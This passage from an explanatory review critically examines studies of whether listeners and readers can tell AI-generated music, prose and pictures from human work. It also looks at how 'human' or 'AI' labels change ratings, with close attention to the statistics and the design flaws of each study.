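The 28.5 per cent applies to a guesser who names a single song as often as the participants did. Someone who picked evenly among the five options would score 20 per cent. Depending on the scoring rule, a headline could report from the same answers that people were wrong two thirds of the time or right three times in five. Participants did slightly better than guessing under all three rules. The third rule gives a d′ of about 0.3 and almost no bias towards either answer.

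Leaving out the other answers is a reasonable way to get a clear chance level, but it means the 53 and 66 per cent come from listeners' more confident answers, because people are more likely to name one song when they think they hear a difference. When all answers are counted, the gap between random and similar pairs shrinks from 13 percentage points to about seven.

The result for random pairs is also less precise than "no better than guessing" suggests. If about 350 answers named one song, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 48 to 58 per cent. The test therefore can't rule out a modest ability to hear the difference, a limitation it shares with the test of Tohar and colleagues' digital poet.

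### Why similarity might help

Alexander made his test harder by choosing AI pictures that looked like human art, but his respondents judged one picture at a time. These listeners compared two songs, so pairing an AI song with a human song it closely resembles may not make the task harder in the same way.

Features that two songs share don't help a listener tell which one is AI-made. If one song is rap and the other metal, they differ in tempo, instruments and vocal style, but nearly all of these differences have nothing to do with who made the songs. Some may mislead the listener. One participant wrote that AI can make a rap song more easily than a heavy metal song "without messing up too much", a belief that favours choosing the rap song as the AI-made one whenever the two genres are paired. Two similar electronic tracks have fewer irrelevant differences, so a strange voice or a metallic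 noise stands out.

Participants left 317 comments, and those who had answered correctly were more likely to mention the sound, the technical quality or the vocals. De Sousa and Figueiredo then separated the vocals from the music and trained a classifier that told AI voices from human ones with 90 per cent accuracy. The AI voices had more energy at high frequencies, between about 5 and 8 kilohertz, and less below 1 kilohertz. The researchers suggest that this may be why listeners called some voices robotic or metallic.

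The standard model of paired comparisons can test whether cancellation is enough to explain the gap. In this model, a listener's impression of each song consists of a fixed difference between AI and human songs, plus variation from style and variation from everything else. The chance of picking the AI song is

P(correct) = Φ(μ / √(2(σ²(style) + σ²(other))))

where μ is the average difference in impression between AI and human songs, the two σ² terms are the variances, and Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. Perfect matching removes the style term. To raise accuracy from 53 to 66 per cent in this way, style would have to account for about 97 per cent of all the variation. That is hard to believe. If true accuracy on random pairs were 58 per cent, the top of the confidence interval, the required share would be a more plausible 76 per cent. Cancellation may well contribute, but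 either the 53 per cent is too low by chance or something else also separated the two sets of pairs.

### Did similarity cause the difference?

*Echoes of Humanity* states as fact in its abstract that listeners' reliability "causally increases when pairs are similar". This claim rests on the crossover design, in which each person judged both kinds of pair in random order, so neither differences in listeners' skill nor tiredness can explain the gap.

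The researchers randomised the order of the pairs, but not which songs went into which set. The ten AI songs in the similar pairs were different from the five in the random pool and may have been easier to recognise. If half the listeners had heard each AI song beside a similar human song and the other half had heard it beside an unrelated one, any difference would have come from the pairing.

The researchers checked whether genre or lyrics explained the gap between random and similar pairs. When they left out classical and ambient music, which appeared only in the similar set, the scores stayed at 53 per cent for random pairs and 66 per cent for similar pairs. When they looked only at songs with lyrics, the score for random pairs was again 53 per cent, but the score for similar pairs rose to 75. Genre and lyrics therefore don't explain the gap. However, the nine-point rise means that some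 similar pairs were much easier than others, so the choice of ten pairs matters a great deal.

The paper's statistics account for this variation in different ways. A binomial test treats every answer as a separate coin toss, and by that test the score for similar pairs would occur by luck less than once in a billion times (p < 10⁻⁹). This is strong evidence that listeners could tell those particular songs apart, but it doesn't show that similarity was the reason, or that ten other similar pairs would give the same score.

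The paper's main model, a mixed-effects logistic regression, comes closer to the right question. It predicts whether an answer is correct and allows each pair its own level of difficulty. Similarity multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8 (p = 0.0999). This is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the paper marks it with a star because its loosest threshold is 0.1.

An appendix repeats the analysis with six simpler models and reports that the effect is always significant. From the main model to the first of the six, the estimated effect hardly changes, from 0.61 to 0.58 on a logarithmic scale, but p falls from 0.0999 to 0.0005. All six leave out the differences in difficulty between pairs and the grouping of answers by participant, so their agreement doesn't address the objection that the songs differed.

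| Model | Effect of similarity (log odds) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, with a difficulty for each pair | 0.61 | 0.0999 |
| Same predictors, without pair or participant effects | 0.58 | 0.0005 |
| Demographic predictors only, over all answers | 0.33 | 0.0105 |
| No participant details, over all answers | 0.31 | 0.012 |

Even the p-value of 0.0999 may be too low. The main model treats each random combination of songs as a separate pair, although all the pairs draw on the same five AI songs. If one of those songs has an obviously artificial voice, every pair that includes it will be easy. If the spread between works is 15 points, as assumed for the Bach contests, the 13-point gap would have a standard error of about nine points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 13 points or more about one time in seven.

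The last two models in the table, which cover all answers, don't use the participant's choice of answer as a predictor. The other models do, although the kind of pair may affect whether someone names one song or says "both". Adjusting for something that the treatment can change weakens the protection that randomisation gives. The last two models still show an effect, but they don't account for differences between songs.

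Using the answer as a predictor also makes the main model look better than it is. The paper reports a McFadden's R² (a measure of model fit) of 0.44 and calls this "more than acceptable". De Sousa and Figueiredo take it as a sign that the difficulty of the pairs and differences between listeners mattered. But "both", "neither" and "can't say" are always wrong, so a model whose only predictor was whether the listener had named one song would already reach about 0.40.

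The appendices include one more analysis, based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each question a discrimination score, which measures how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with a person's ability. The average score was 0.024 for similar pairs and 0.016 for random ones. The paper calls this difference a large effect that confirms its causal claim, because the difference is large compared with the variation between pairs. But it also notes that scores below 0.35 are very low, so both kinds of pair barely separated good listeners from bad ones. This analysis also compares different songs.

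The two sets may also have differed in recording quality. The Suno files were 192 kilobits per second and the Jamendo files 320, and the researchers had no control over how the human songs had been recorded or mixed. They argue that the bit rates made no difference, because listeners were guessing on random pairs. That argument doesn't apply to similar pairs, where listeners were not guessing and small differences in sound would be easiest to notice.

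### The Beethoven filter

The researchers used answers from 308 of the 653 people who logged in. Of the rest, 149 left before the fifth and last pair, an attention check that paired the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with an AI song that began "This is not a human song". To stay in the analysis, people had to answer correctly and say that they knew the Beethoven. This excluded 167 of the 504 who got that far. The researchers then removed 29 more who said they had heard one of the earlier songs.

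Attention checks are meant to remove people who click at random, but this one also tested musical knowledge. Someone could listen carefully, identify the AI song and still fail for not recognising the symphony. About three quarters of the final participants were native Portuguese speakers. The paper quotes the AI song's words in English, and if they were sung in English, they would have been less helpful to people who knew little of the language.

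The last exclusion is easier to justify. The songs were by little-known artists or Suno users, so the researchers doubted that anyone who claimed to know one was paying attention. If the claim was true, the person might also have known who made the song.

The filter can't easily explain the gap between similar and random pairs, because it removed each excluded person's answers to both. It probably raised the overall scores. In the main model, more than ten years of playing an instrument multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.5, and people with that experience are presumably more likely to recognise Beethoven. The researchers have published their data, so anyone can check how the excluded people did.

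Participants could pass the check without listening to everything. The songs lasted from one and a half to four minutes, so hearing both songs in a pair took at least three minutes. Participants spent an average of 2.98 minutes on each pair, including the time needed to answer. Many must therefore have judged at least some songs from an excerpt they chose themselves.

### Many listeners or many songs

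Ipsos set quotas to match each country's population, so Deezer's 3 per cent is probably a good estimate of the share of adults up to 65 who would pass that test with those three tracks. The survey used only two AI tracks, so it can't support a general claim about AI music. It also can't support the claim that "97 per cent can't tell", even for those two tracks.

*Echoes of Humanity* used 15 AI songs, but its participants were mostly volunteers recruited through a Brazilian university, along with 100 paid English speakers. Assuming the same 15-point spread between songs, the 66 per cent score for similar pairs would have a margin of error of about 11 points and would still be above chance. The 53 per cent score for random pairs, based on five AI songs, would have a margin of about 14 points. Scientific American called that score "close to guessing", but other songs from the same forum could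 plausibly have produced 65 per cent.

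## Expert and general readers of the same excerpts

Expert and general readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same excerpts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both groups compare short prose passages by trained writers and by AI, without saying which was which. The experts were 28 people from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, and the general readers were 516 people with college degrees. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the experts thought the human passages were better written, while the general readers leaned towards the AI passages.

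### Prompted and fine-tuned AI

Every passage imitated one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. Writers and models received the same brief: twenty sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a real passage to recreate in up to 450 words. Three of the 28 experts wrote a version for each author, producing 150 human excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, produced 50 excerpts each.

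For a second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Each resulting model wrote one excerpt, which was compared with all three human versions.

Three experts and 19 or 21 general readers judged each pair on each of two questions. For quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it.

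| Share of votes for the AI excerpt | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted AI, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 58% | 70% |

The figures for prompted models are averages across three models with very different results. On quality, experts chose Claude's excerpts 43 per cent of the time and the other two models' 19 per cent. The confidence interval for Claude, 33 to 54 per cent, includes 50 per cent, so the experts may not have thought its prose worse than the human writers'.

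The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, so the fairest before-and-after comparison uses that model alone. Its share of the experts' quality votes rose from 19 to 58 per cent, and its share of the general readers' votes rose from 62 to 70 per cent. Fine-tuning changed the experts' votes far more, though the two comparisons also used different sets of authors.

An earlier analysis, with fewer general readers, found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning. With 516 general readers, the difference became significant, and Chakrabarty and colleagues now say that the groups did not converge.

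### Why an odds ratio of 8.16 means 74 per cent

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. When experts voted on style, the fine-tuned AI won 74 per cent of the votes, a little under three to one. The paper gives this as an odds ratio of 8.16 and also describes it as an "8-fold preference", which most people would take to mean eight votes for the AI for every vote for a human, or 89 per cent.

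The gap comes from how the statistical model arranges the data. Each vote enters as two rows, one for the AI excerpt and one for the human excerpt, each marked as chosen or not chosen. If the AI wins a share p of the votes, the odds of choosing an AI excerpt are p/(1 − p), and the odds of choosing a human excerpt are the reverse, (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

OR = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]²

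With p at 0.741, the simple odds are 2.86, and their square is 8.16. The regression table confirms this. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate for human excerpts is −1.050 and the added effect of being an AI excerpt is 2.100. The added effect is exactly twice as large, with the opposite sign, because the second row of every vote mirrors the first.

| Votes | Reported odds ratio | Simple odds | AI's actual share | Share if the ratio were simple odds |
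|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style, fine-tuned | 8.16 | 2.86 | 74% | 89% |
| Experts, quality, fine-tuned | 1.87 | 1.37 | 58% | 65% |
| General readers, style, fine-tuned | 16.65 | 4.08 | 80% | 94% |
| General readers, quality, fine-tuned | 5.42 | 2.33 | 70% | 84% |

For prompted AI, the squaring exaggerates the experts' preference for human writing, which was about two and a half to one rather than "six- to eight-fold." The squaring is only approximate here, because the researchers averaged over three models on the logarithmic scale.

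The calculation is correct. The odds of choosing an AI excerpt were 8.16 times the odds of choosing a human one, and the p-values are unaffected because the standard error doubles along with the log-odds estimate. But comparisons between studies can mislead, because another researcher might enter each vote once, report odds of 2.86 for an identical result, and appear to have found a much weaker preference. The share of votes avoids this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that share, but their abstract gives only the odds ratios.

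### How the researchers prepared the AI excerpts

The researchers took one excerpt from each fine-tuned model rather than picking the best of several. They did replace outputs that copied phrases from the original passage or left out required content, which they say happened rarely. They then instructed ordinary GPT-4o to correct grammar, spelling and "any other awkward construction/ logical inconsistency" in the fine-tuned outputs.

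Chakrabarty and colleagues describe no such clean-up for the human excerpts or the prompted AI's, and one human excerpt reached readers with the misspelling "fanatasizing". Apparently only the fine-tuned AI's excerpts were copy-edited, in a test where awkward prose would lose votes. Some of the gain credited to fine-tuning may therefore have come from the editing. This matters to the claim that fine-tuning itself won the experts over, though it hardly affects the claim that a cheap automated process can produce prose that readers like. Giving all the excerpts the same clean-up would have settled the question.

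The models' original training may also have given them an advantage, since many of the passages come from famous books. The researchers left those passages out of the fine-tuning data and checked the results for copied wording, but GPT-4o could still have learned something about the passages beyond their exact words.

The wording of the quality question could also have helped the AI. It included an instruction to consider coherence, effectiveness and fluency, with fluency defined as "natural and smooth writing". Some of the imitated authors write deliberately rough or disjointed prose. A reader without firm views on literary prose might have followed the instruction and chosen the smoother excerpt, while an expert might have largely ignored it.

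### What agreement between readers shows

The experts agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement among raters with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of reader pairs who gave the same answer about an item, averaged over all items, and Pₑ is the share expected if readers had answered independently at the overall rates. Kappa is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

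| Kappa | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Based on these figures, two experts who compared the quality of the same prompted excerpt and its human counterpart would have agreed about 77 per cent of the time. Two general readers would have agreed 55 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent expected by chance.

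Kappa measures whether readers agree about which pairs are exceptions to the overall pattern, so a low kappa does not show that the general readers voted at random. If every reader had a 70 per cent chance of choosing the AI excerpt in every pair, kappa would be zero despite a strong shared preference. The general readers' votes on the quality of the fine-tuned AI come close to this, with 70 per cent for the AI and a kappa of 0.12.

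The average of many ratings can also be stable when individual raters agree little. The Spearman–Brown formula from educational testing estimates the reliability of the average of k raters as kκ/(1 + (k − 1)κ), if kappa is used as the correlation between two raters. For the quality of prompted AI, this gives 0.62 for 19 general readers and 0.68 for three experts. The two panels would rank the pairs about equally consistently, although a single general reader would be much less reliable than a single expert.

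The low kappas show that one general reader's choice is a poor predictor of another's. The claim that general readers prefer AI is based on total votes, which can hide a great deal of indifference. Prompted AI could have received its 57 per cent if 15 per cent of the votes were firm choices for it and the rest were random.

Some of the indifference may have been carelessness. The researchers required a written explanation for every choice and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. That limit was lenient, since finishing two full-length excerpts in 30 seconds would mean reading 1,800 words a minute. Experts earned $75 or $100 for ten comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The gap in agreement may therefore reflect pay and effort as well as training.

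The experts' agreement makes one of their results less certain. They preferred the fine-tuned AI for quality in 58 per cent of 270 votes, three on each of 90 pairs. Correlated votes provide less information than independent ones, as with the show of hands in the Bach contests. The published confidence interval, 52 to 64 per cent, allows for repeated votes by the same reader but not for repeated votes on the same pair. With a kappa of 0.67, the 270 votes are equivalent to about 270/(1 + 2 × 0.67), or 115, independent ones. The interval then runs from about 49 to 67 per cent, which includes an even split. It should be wider still, because each AI excerpt appears in three pairs.

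After the same correction, the experts' 74 per cent for style is still well above half, at roughly 67 to 82 per cent, and the general readers' preferences for the fine-tuned AI also remain. So the experts probably found the fine-tuned AI's writing closer to the authors' styles, but the evidence that they thought it better written is weak.

### Experts as both writers and judges

The 28 experts who judged the excerpts had also written the human ones, although nobody judged their own. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a good writer is likely to be a good reader. They also cite the experts' later fellowships, editorial posts and book contracts as signs of professional standing.

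However, the judges had the same kind of training as the human writers, so they may have recognised habits from their own workshops and taken them for quality. They had also worked from similar briefs and knew what a human attempt was likely to look like. These two biases would favour the human excerpts and might partly explain why the experts disliked prompted AI. They cannot explain why the same experts chose the fine-tuned AI's style three times out of four, unless the experts were unusually hard on colleagues who had attempted the same exercise. A second panel of experts who had written nothing for the study would have removed this doubt.

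The results for individual authors mostly reflect general readers' opinions. The fine-tuned AI won a majority of style votes for 29 of the 30 authors and a majority of quality votes for 28. But each author's total combines 63 votes from general readers with nine from experts, so the AI could win a majority even if all nine experts voted against it.

### Seventy-one music students

Musical training did little to prevent mistakes in a listening test published in August 2026. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) played 18 short melodies to 71 music students in their third year or above. Six were by an AI program, six by a composer, and six by the program with revisions by the composer. The students did not know the sources and chose among these three options for each melody. They got 37.7 per cent right, compared with the 33.3 per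 cent expected from guessing.

| Actual source | Judged AI | Judged collaboration | Judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 31% | 36% | 32% |
| Collaboration | 32% | 37% | 31% |
| Human | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Chang and Jing measured the link between actual and guessed source with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), and found a value of 0.095. The link is statistically significant, but with 1,278 answers even a tiny one would be. All of it comes from the human melodies, which students called human 45 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for the AI melodies. These rates give a d′ of about 0.34, close to the 0.3 for the mostly untrained listeners in *Echoes of Humanity*.

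The third option made it harder to score well. The composer could change at most a fifth of the notes in a collaborative melody, and the students answered almost the same way for these melodies as for the unrevised ones. If "AI" counts as a mistake for a melody that was at least four fifths AI-made, listeners will score poorly even if they heard a real difference between AI and human melodies.

The melodies were also unusually alike. Chang composed all the human ones, trained the program on sixteen of his own vocal works, and adjusted it until he was satisfied with how it sounded. Students were therefore trying to distinguish one composer from a program he had built to resemble him. Three experts rated ten candidates of each kind, and the researchers selected six of each with relatively high ratings. Every melody used the same virtual instrument and lasted 20 to 30 seconds. These choices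 were reasonable for studying the program, but the result provides little evidence about AI music in general.

Inattention may also have lowered the score. Chang and Jing excluded 29 of 100 students for finishing in less than about 7.4 minutes. Just playing the melodies takes six to nine minutes, and each melody came with ten questions, so a student could pass this cutoff without thinking much about the answers.

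The students still preferred the human melodies. On a seven-point scale, they gave them an average of 4.25, compared with 4.01 for the collaborative melodies and 3.82 for the AI ones, so a difference they could seldom identify may have affected their enjoyment. They also gave higher ratings to melodies they thought were human. Among the AI melodies alone, those they took for human scored 4.28 and those they took for AI scored 3.41, after adjustment for confidence. As with the favourite pictures in Alexander's test, the data do not show whether the guess influenced the liking or the reverse.

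### When training helps

Chang and Jing tested no untrained listeners, so their experiment cannot show whether musical training helped. *MuSpike* (Liang, Tang and Zeng, 2025) compared 48 people without musical training, 15 amateur players and 13 people with academic training. The AI pieces came from spiking neural networks, an experimental type of network that imitates how nerve cells fire. The untrained group got 58.55 per cent right, the amateurs 82.85 per cent and the academically trained group 78.67 per cent.

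The large apparent benefit of training is hard to interpret because 750 of the 810 pieces were AI-made. Answering "AI" every time would have scored 92.6 per cent, more than any of the three groups. The academically trained listeners recognised only 28.2 per cent of the human pieces, so much of their apparent skill may have been a readiness to answer "AI". The untrained group's results are also inconsistent. Liang and colleagues report that it scored below 50 per cent on the human pieces and on every model's pieces, but 58.55 per cent overall. Perhaps they counted "uncertain" answers in one calculation but not the other.

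The listeners' ratings are more informative. On a five-point scale for pleasantness, amateurs gave the best model's pieces 1.56 and human pieces 3.59. The academically trained group gave that model 2.31, slightly more than the untrained group's 2.24, so more formal education did not make listeners harsher towards the AI. Liang and colleagues suggest that wide exposure to different styles made the experts more tolerant.

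Other studies distinguish between kinds of experience that the word "training" combines. *A Comprehensive Survey for Evaluation Methodologies of AI-Generated Music* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that grouped 117 people by their experience of classical music. The more experienced listeners were better at telling human pieces from a model's. In *Echoes of Humanity*, both practice at an instrument and prior knowledge of AI music were associated with better scores. Neither study assigned people to learn anything, so keen listeners may have sought out the experience themselves.

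Research on human performers suggests that musical training helps listeners with only some judgements. According to the studies reviewed in *Exploring the Interpersonal Level of Music Performance Anxiety* (2022), musicians can hear differences in expressiveness from sound alone, while non-musicians also need to see the player. But training may not help people recognise the emotion a performer intends, and musicians may judge performances on their own instrument better than those on other instruments.

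Training probably helps when the items contain a difference that the training has taught people to notice. Pianists learn to notice touch and timing, but Chang and Jing removed both by playing every melody on one virtual instrument. People who know a genre can recognize a wrong harmony or a cliché, and people who have seen a lot of AI output learn the patterns typical of particular models. The readers of classical Chinese poetry who did worse than software knew the genre well, but that didn't guarantee that they knew those patterns. The modest advantage of professional artists in Alexander's picture test could have come from knowledge of art or from familiarity with AI images.

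### Whose judgement counts

When experts and general readers disagree about which of two passages is better written, one view is that the experts see faults that others miss. In explaining their choices, the experts often pointed independently to the same words, which supports this view. When three experts read GPT-4o's prompted imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, two objected to a simile about spaghetti and two to one about tarot cards. One also noticed that the last line only repeated what the narrator had already said. Anyone can check such complaints against the text. The experts also changed their votes when fine-tuning changed the prose.

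The opposing view is that experts enforce a convention. One expert preferred a human imitation of Junot Díaz to Gemini's because it showed rather than told, which is a standard rule in writing workshops. A reader who likes feelings spelled out has a different taste and has not overlooked anything. On this view, the experts' agreement scores (kappas) are high because they attended similar programmes.

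The experts' comments on one human imitation of Tulathimutte could support either side. An expert praised its "clipped and affectless" sentences when it was paired with the prompted AI's passage, but when it was paired with the fine-tuned AI's, an expert treated the same restraint as a fault and called it "very distant and expository". A defender of the experts can answer that a vote between two passages is always relative, and that prose can be more controlled than one alternative and duller than another.

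Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for measurable faults. The experts voted less often for excerpts that Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, scored as likely to be AI-made. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4 per cent of this link, and three textual features together accounted for about a quarter. The rest could reflect subtler faults or the experts' suspicion that a machine had written the passage. Pangram scored nearly all the human excerpts near 0 and nearly all the prompted ones near 1, so its score adds little information if we already know who wrote each excerpt.

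All 28 experts lived in the United States, so experts with different schooling would provide better evidence. If critics and editors trained elsewhere objected to the same passages, shared workshop rules would be a less likely explanation. Researchers could also ask general readers to reread the excerpts and discuss them before voting again. If their votes moved towards the experts' choices, that would suggest the experts had noticed something real, provided that no expert took part in the discussion.

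For some purposes, the dispute doesn't need to be settled. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether AI imitations could take sales from the writers whose books trained the AI, a question that matters in American copyright law. The answer depends on what buyers will accept, even if every expert thinks they are wrong. The general readers resemble buyers more closely than the experts do, but the researchers recruited them by education, country of birth and record on a survey website, not by whether they buy literary fiction. The sample could therefore include people who voted for an imitation of Annie Ernaux but would never pay for one of her novels.

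## The same work under a human or an AI label

The readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study did not know who had written each passage. But someone choosing a novel in a shop sees the author's name, which may change how much they like the prose. A label effect is a change in a rating that comes only from what raters hear or read about the maker.

### One work, two labels

To measure a label effect, researchers take one work, tell some people that a human made it and others that an AI did, and decide at random who gets which label. Everyone judges the same notes or brushstrokes, so apart from chance, any difference in the average ratings comes from the label. This identical-stimulus design is more informative than comparing human works labelled "human" with AI works labelled "AI". If a label adds the same amount to every work, the difference in that second comparison is

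D = [Q(human) − Q(AI)] + [L(human) − L(AI)]

where Q is the rating that each set of works would get if both carried the same label, and L is what each label adds. A single difference cannot separate the two brackets. When one work carries both labels, the first bracket is zero.

Without labels, a comparison of human and AI works still mixes the maker's identity with everything else that differs between the works. In their August 2026 review of 18 listening studies, He and Sun describe an experiment in which 88 people watched videos with human-composed or AI-generated soundtracks. Viewers' pupils widened more with the AI music. But the soundtracks were different pieces, and viewers found the human one more familiar, so their pupils may have responded to the composition, the recording or the novelty.

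Balancing the labels also controls for differences between works. In *Where does the bias begin?*, 65 people saw pairs of paintings, one labelled as human-created and the other as AI-generated. All the paintings were AI-generated, and each carried the human label for one group and the AI label for the other, so differences in the paintings' appeal affected both labels equally.

In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, people who believed that humans had made a set of artworks gave them an average impression score of 5.12, while people who believed that an AI had made them gave an average of 4.47. The paper reports an effect size of 0.22, but its means and standard deviations imply a gap of about 0.73 standard deviations.

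A difference in ratings between the two labels does not show whether "AI" lowers ratings or "human" raises them. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Exploring listeners’ perceptions of AI-generated and human-composed music for functional emotional applications*, therefore presented music with correct, incorrect or no labels. Listeners who see no label may still make their own assumptions about the composer.

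### Classical, electronic and pop music

*AI composer bias* (Shank, Stefanik and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 136 to 399 listeners each, all using music written by human composers. In the first experiment, 295 people heard electronic or classical excerpts, guessed whether a human or an AI had composed each one, and rated how much they liked it. They attributed electronic excerpts to AI more often than classical ones, and gave lower ratings to excerpts they thought an AI had composed.

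People might assume that music they dislike is by a machine, so the researchers next told listeners who the composer was. Telling them that an AI had composed electronic music had no measurable effect on how much they liked it. The researchers suspected that electronic music sounds machine-made anyway, so they switched to classical excerpts that sounded human. People liked these excerpts less when they believed that an AI had composed them.

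The explanation is plausible, but a significant result for one genre and a non-significant result for another do not show that the genres differ. If the AI label lowered liking by 0.3 points for classical music and 0.2 for electronic, each with a standard error of 0.12, only the first effect would be significant. Yet the difference between them would be 0.1 with a standard error of 0.17, which could easily be due to chance. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* tested directly whether the effect of composer information varied across 15 subgenres and found no sign that it did. However, that analysis was insensitive because it treated differences in quality between songs as random error, even though every group heard the same songs.

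For pop, He and Sun summarise a 2025 experiment by Chia, Hartanto and Tong, in which 64 people rated eight AI-generated songs with randomly assigned labels. Most ratings did not differ between the labels, and songs labelled as AI-made scored higher on positive emotion. PsyPost's headline, *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias*, is accurate about this experiment, but the sample was too small to show that pop listeners don't care who made a song. With 65 people, *Where does the bias begin?* could reliably detect only gaps of 0.35 standard deviations or more. The higher score for positive emotion is weak evidence, because the researchers compared about seven measures. If these were independent and the label had no effect, at least one would differ significantly about three times in ten.

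### The pianist who pretended to play

Ansani, Koehler and colleagues (2025), in *AI performer bias*, showed 120 people three classical piano performances, each in two versions with identical audio. In one version, a professional pianist pretended to play. In the other, the piano played by itself, supposedly controlled by an AI. People found the pianist's version more likeable, engaging and emotionally positive, and of higher quality. Musical expertise made no measurable difference to these effects, but attitudes towards AI did.

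When the researchers asked how the two versions differed, participants described differences in rhythm, tempo, dynamics and dissonance, none of which existed. The question may have encouraged these answers by implying that the versions differed. Still, the answers show that raters can sincerely describe musical faults that are not in the recording, so their explanations are weak evidence of what they heard.

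Only one of the two versions showed a person moving at the keyboard, which could have raised its ratings even if nobody had mentioned AI. A third version, with the same self-playing piano described as replaying a human performance, would have separated the effect of the label from the effect of seeing a performer.

### Stories that listeners imagine

Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, asked people whether they had imagined a story while listening to instrumental music. In their first study, 99 American adults heard six one-minute classical clips, all by human composers but played on synthetic instruments so that an AI composer would seem plausible. The more strongly people believed that a human had composed a clip, the more likely they were to have imagined a story.

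The influence could have run either way, as with liking and guessed authorship in Alexander's picture test. The music itself could also explain the link, because an atonal piece may sound artificial and suggest few stories. Wu and Holmes therefore assigned the labels themselves in their second study. They used four of the human pieces and four by AIVA, a composing program, which based its pieces on the human ones and matched their tempo and key. The screen showed "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI" while each clip played, and both kinds of music appeared under both labels.

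The 300 listeners imagined a story for 57 per cent of clips with the human label and 50 per cent of those with the AI label, a difference of about half a story per person over eight clips. They also found their stories slightly more engaging under the human label, at 3.42 against 3.23 on a six-point scale. If the true effect on engagement is that large, an experiment with 64 listeners and eight pieces would detect it only a little more than half the time, so the pop result does not contradict this one.

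Whether a human or an AI had actually composed the music made no measurable difference, though the sample was small, with only four pieces by each. Wu and Holmes also report two earlier, smaller studies that used long descriptions of the composer instead of short labels. The effects were in the same direction but mostly not significant.

### The pattern across studies

According to He and Sun, AI labels affect considered judgements such as liking, quality and authenticity more consistently than they affect immediate responses such as arousal. They suggest that sound acts on the emotions fairly directly, while beliefs about the maker influence people when they reflect on the music. But people may also find it easier to adjust a rating of quality than an immediate response to suit what they think the researchers expect. Someone who sees "human" and "AI" labels on successive clips can easily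 guess the purpose of the experiment.

The review includes several exceptions to the general pattern, and it does not calculate an average effect because the studies measured such different things. It also excludes preprints, dissertations and working papers. If journals are more likely to publish experiments that find a label effect, the published studies will make the effect look more reliable than it is.

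A large experiment that appeared after the review found no significant effect. Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (*Moral echoes*, 2026) told 400 people that they were studying music and memory. Each person heard three songs in Norwegian, a language they did not understand, and read a description of each song's maker. Half the participants read about human musicians and the other half about AI models. In each set, one maker behaved well, one behaved badly and one was neutral. The badly behaved human, for example, faced allegations of abusing and intimidating aspiring artists.

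| Rating from 0 to 100 | Change for an AI maker (95% interval) | Change for an immoral maker (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −4.1 (−10.1 to 1.9) | −8.4 (−12.6 to −4.3) |
| Beauty | −5.7 (−11.5 to 0.1) | −8.3 (−12.3 to −4.3) |
| Feeling moved | −4.3 (−10.4 to 1.8) | −6.6 (−10.8 to −2.3) |
| Creativity | −4.1 (−9.7 to 1.5) | −5.9 (−9.2 to −2.5) |

The first column compares AI with human makers who were described neutrally, and the second compares immoral with neutral human musicians. Fleckenstein and colleagues report no effect of whether the maker was human, but every estimate in the first column is negative, and the intervals include both no penalty and a penalty of about ten points. The estimates for immorality are more precise because each listener rated a song by an immoral maker and a song by a neutral one. The experiment is good evidence that the maker's conduct matters, but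 it doesn't settle whether these listeners also penalised AI.

### Liking AI pictures without knowing it

People's beliefs about who made a work can affect their ratings even without a label. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, showed 201 British adults 20 pictures by the image generator Midjourney and 20 by humans. Participants rated how much they liked each picture and judged its likely origin on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI).

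Participants could not identify the AI pictures, which scored 41.7 on this scale against 43.3 for the human ones. They also liked the AI pictures more, rating them 59.2 out of 100 against 47.3. Yet the more strongly they believed that a picture was AI-made, the less they liked it, by about five points for each standard deviation of belief. These results are compatible because people's beliefs were almost unrelated to the truth. A Midjourney picture could benefit both from looking good and from being taken for human work, while a human painting mistaken for AI work lost points.

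The 12-point preference for AI pictures depends heavily on how the researchers chose the images. They repeated each prompt until Midjourney produced an acceptable picture, but picked the human works at their own discretion, without considering how appealing they were. They also cropped the human works to a square, and warn that the comparison is not fair.

Grassini and Koivisto found that people liked images less when they believed AI had made them, and interpret this as a negative bias against AI art. Their data don't establish that, because they assigned no labels, and participants may have guessed that an image was AI-made because they disliked it. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which some of the 65 participants rated the attractiveness of 60 images before judging their origin, and the others rated it afterwards. The link between belief and liking was the same in both orders,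 but people who try to keep their answers consistent would produce a link in either order.

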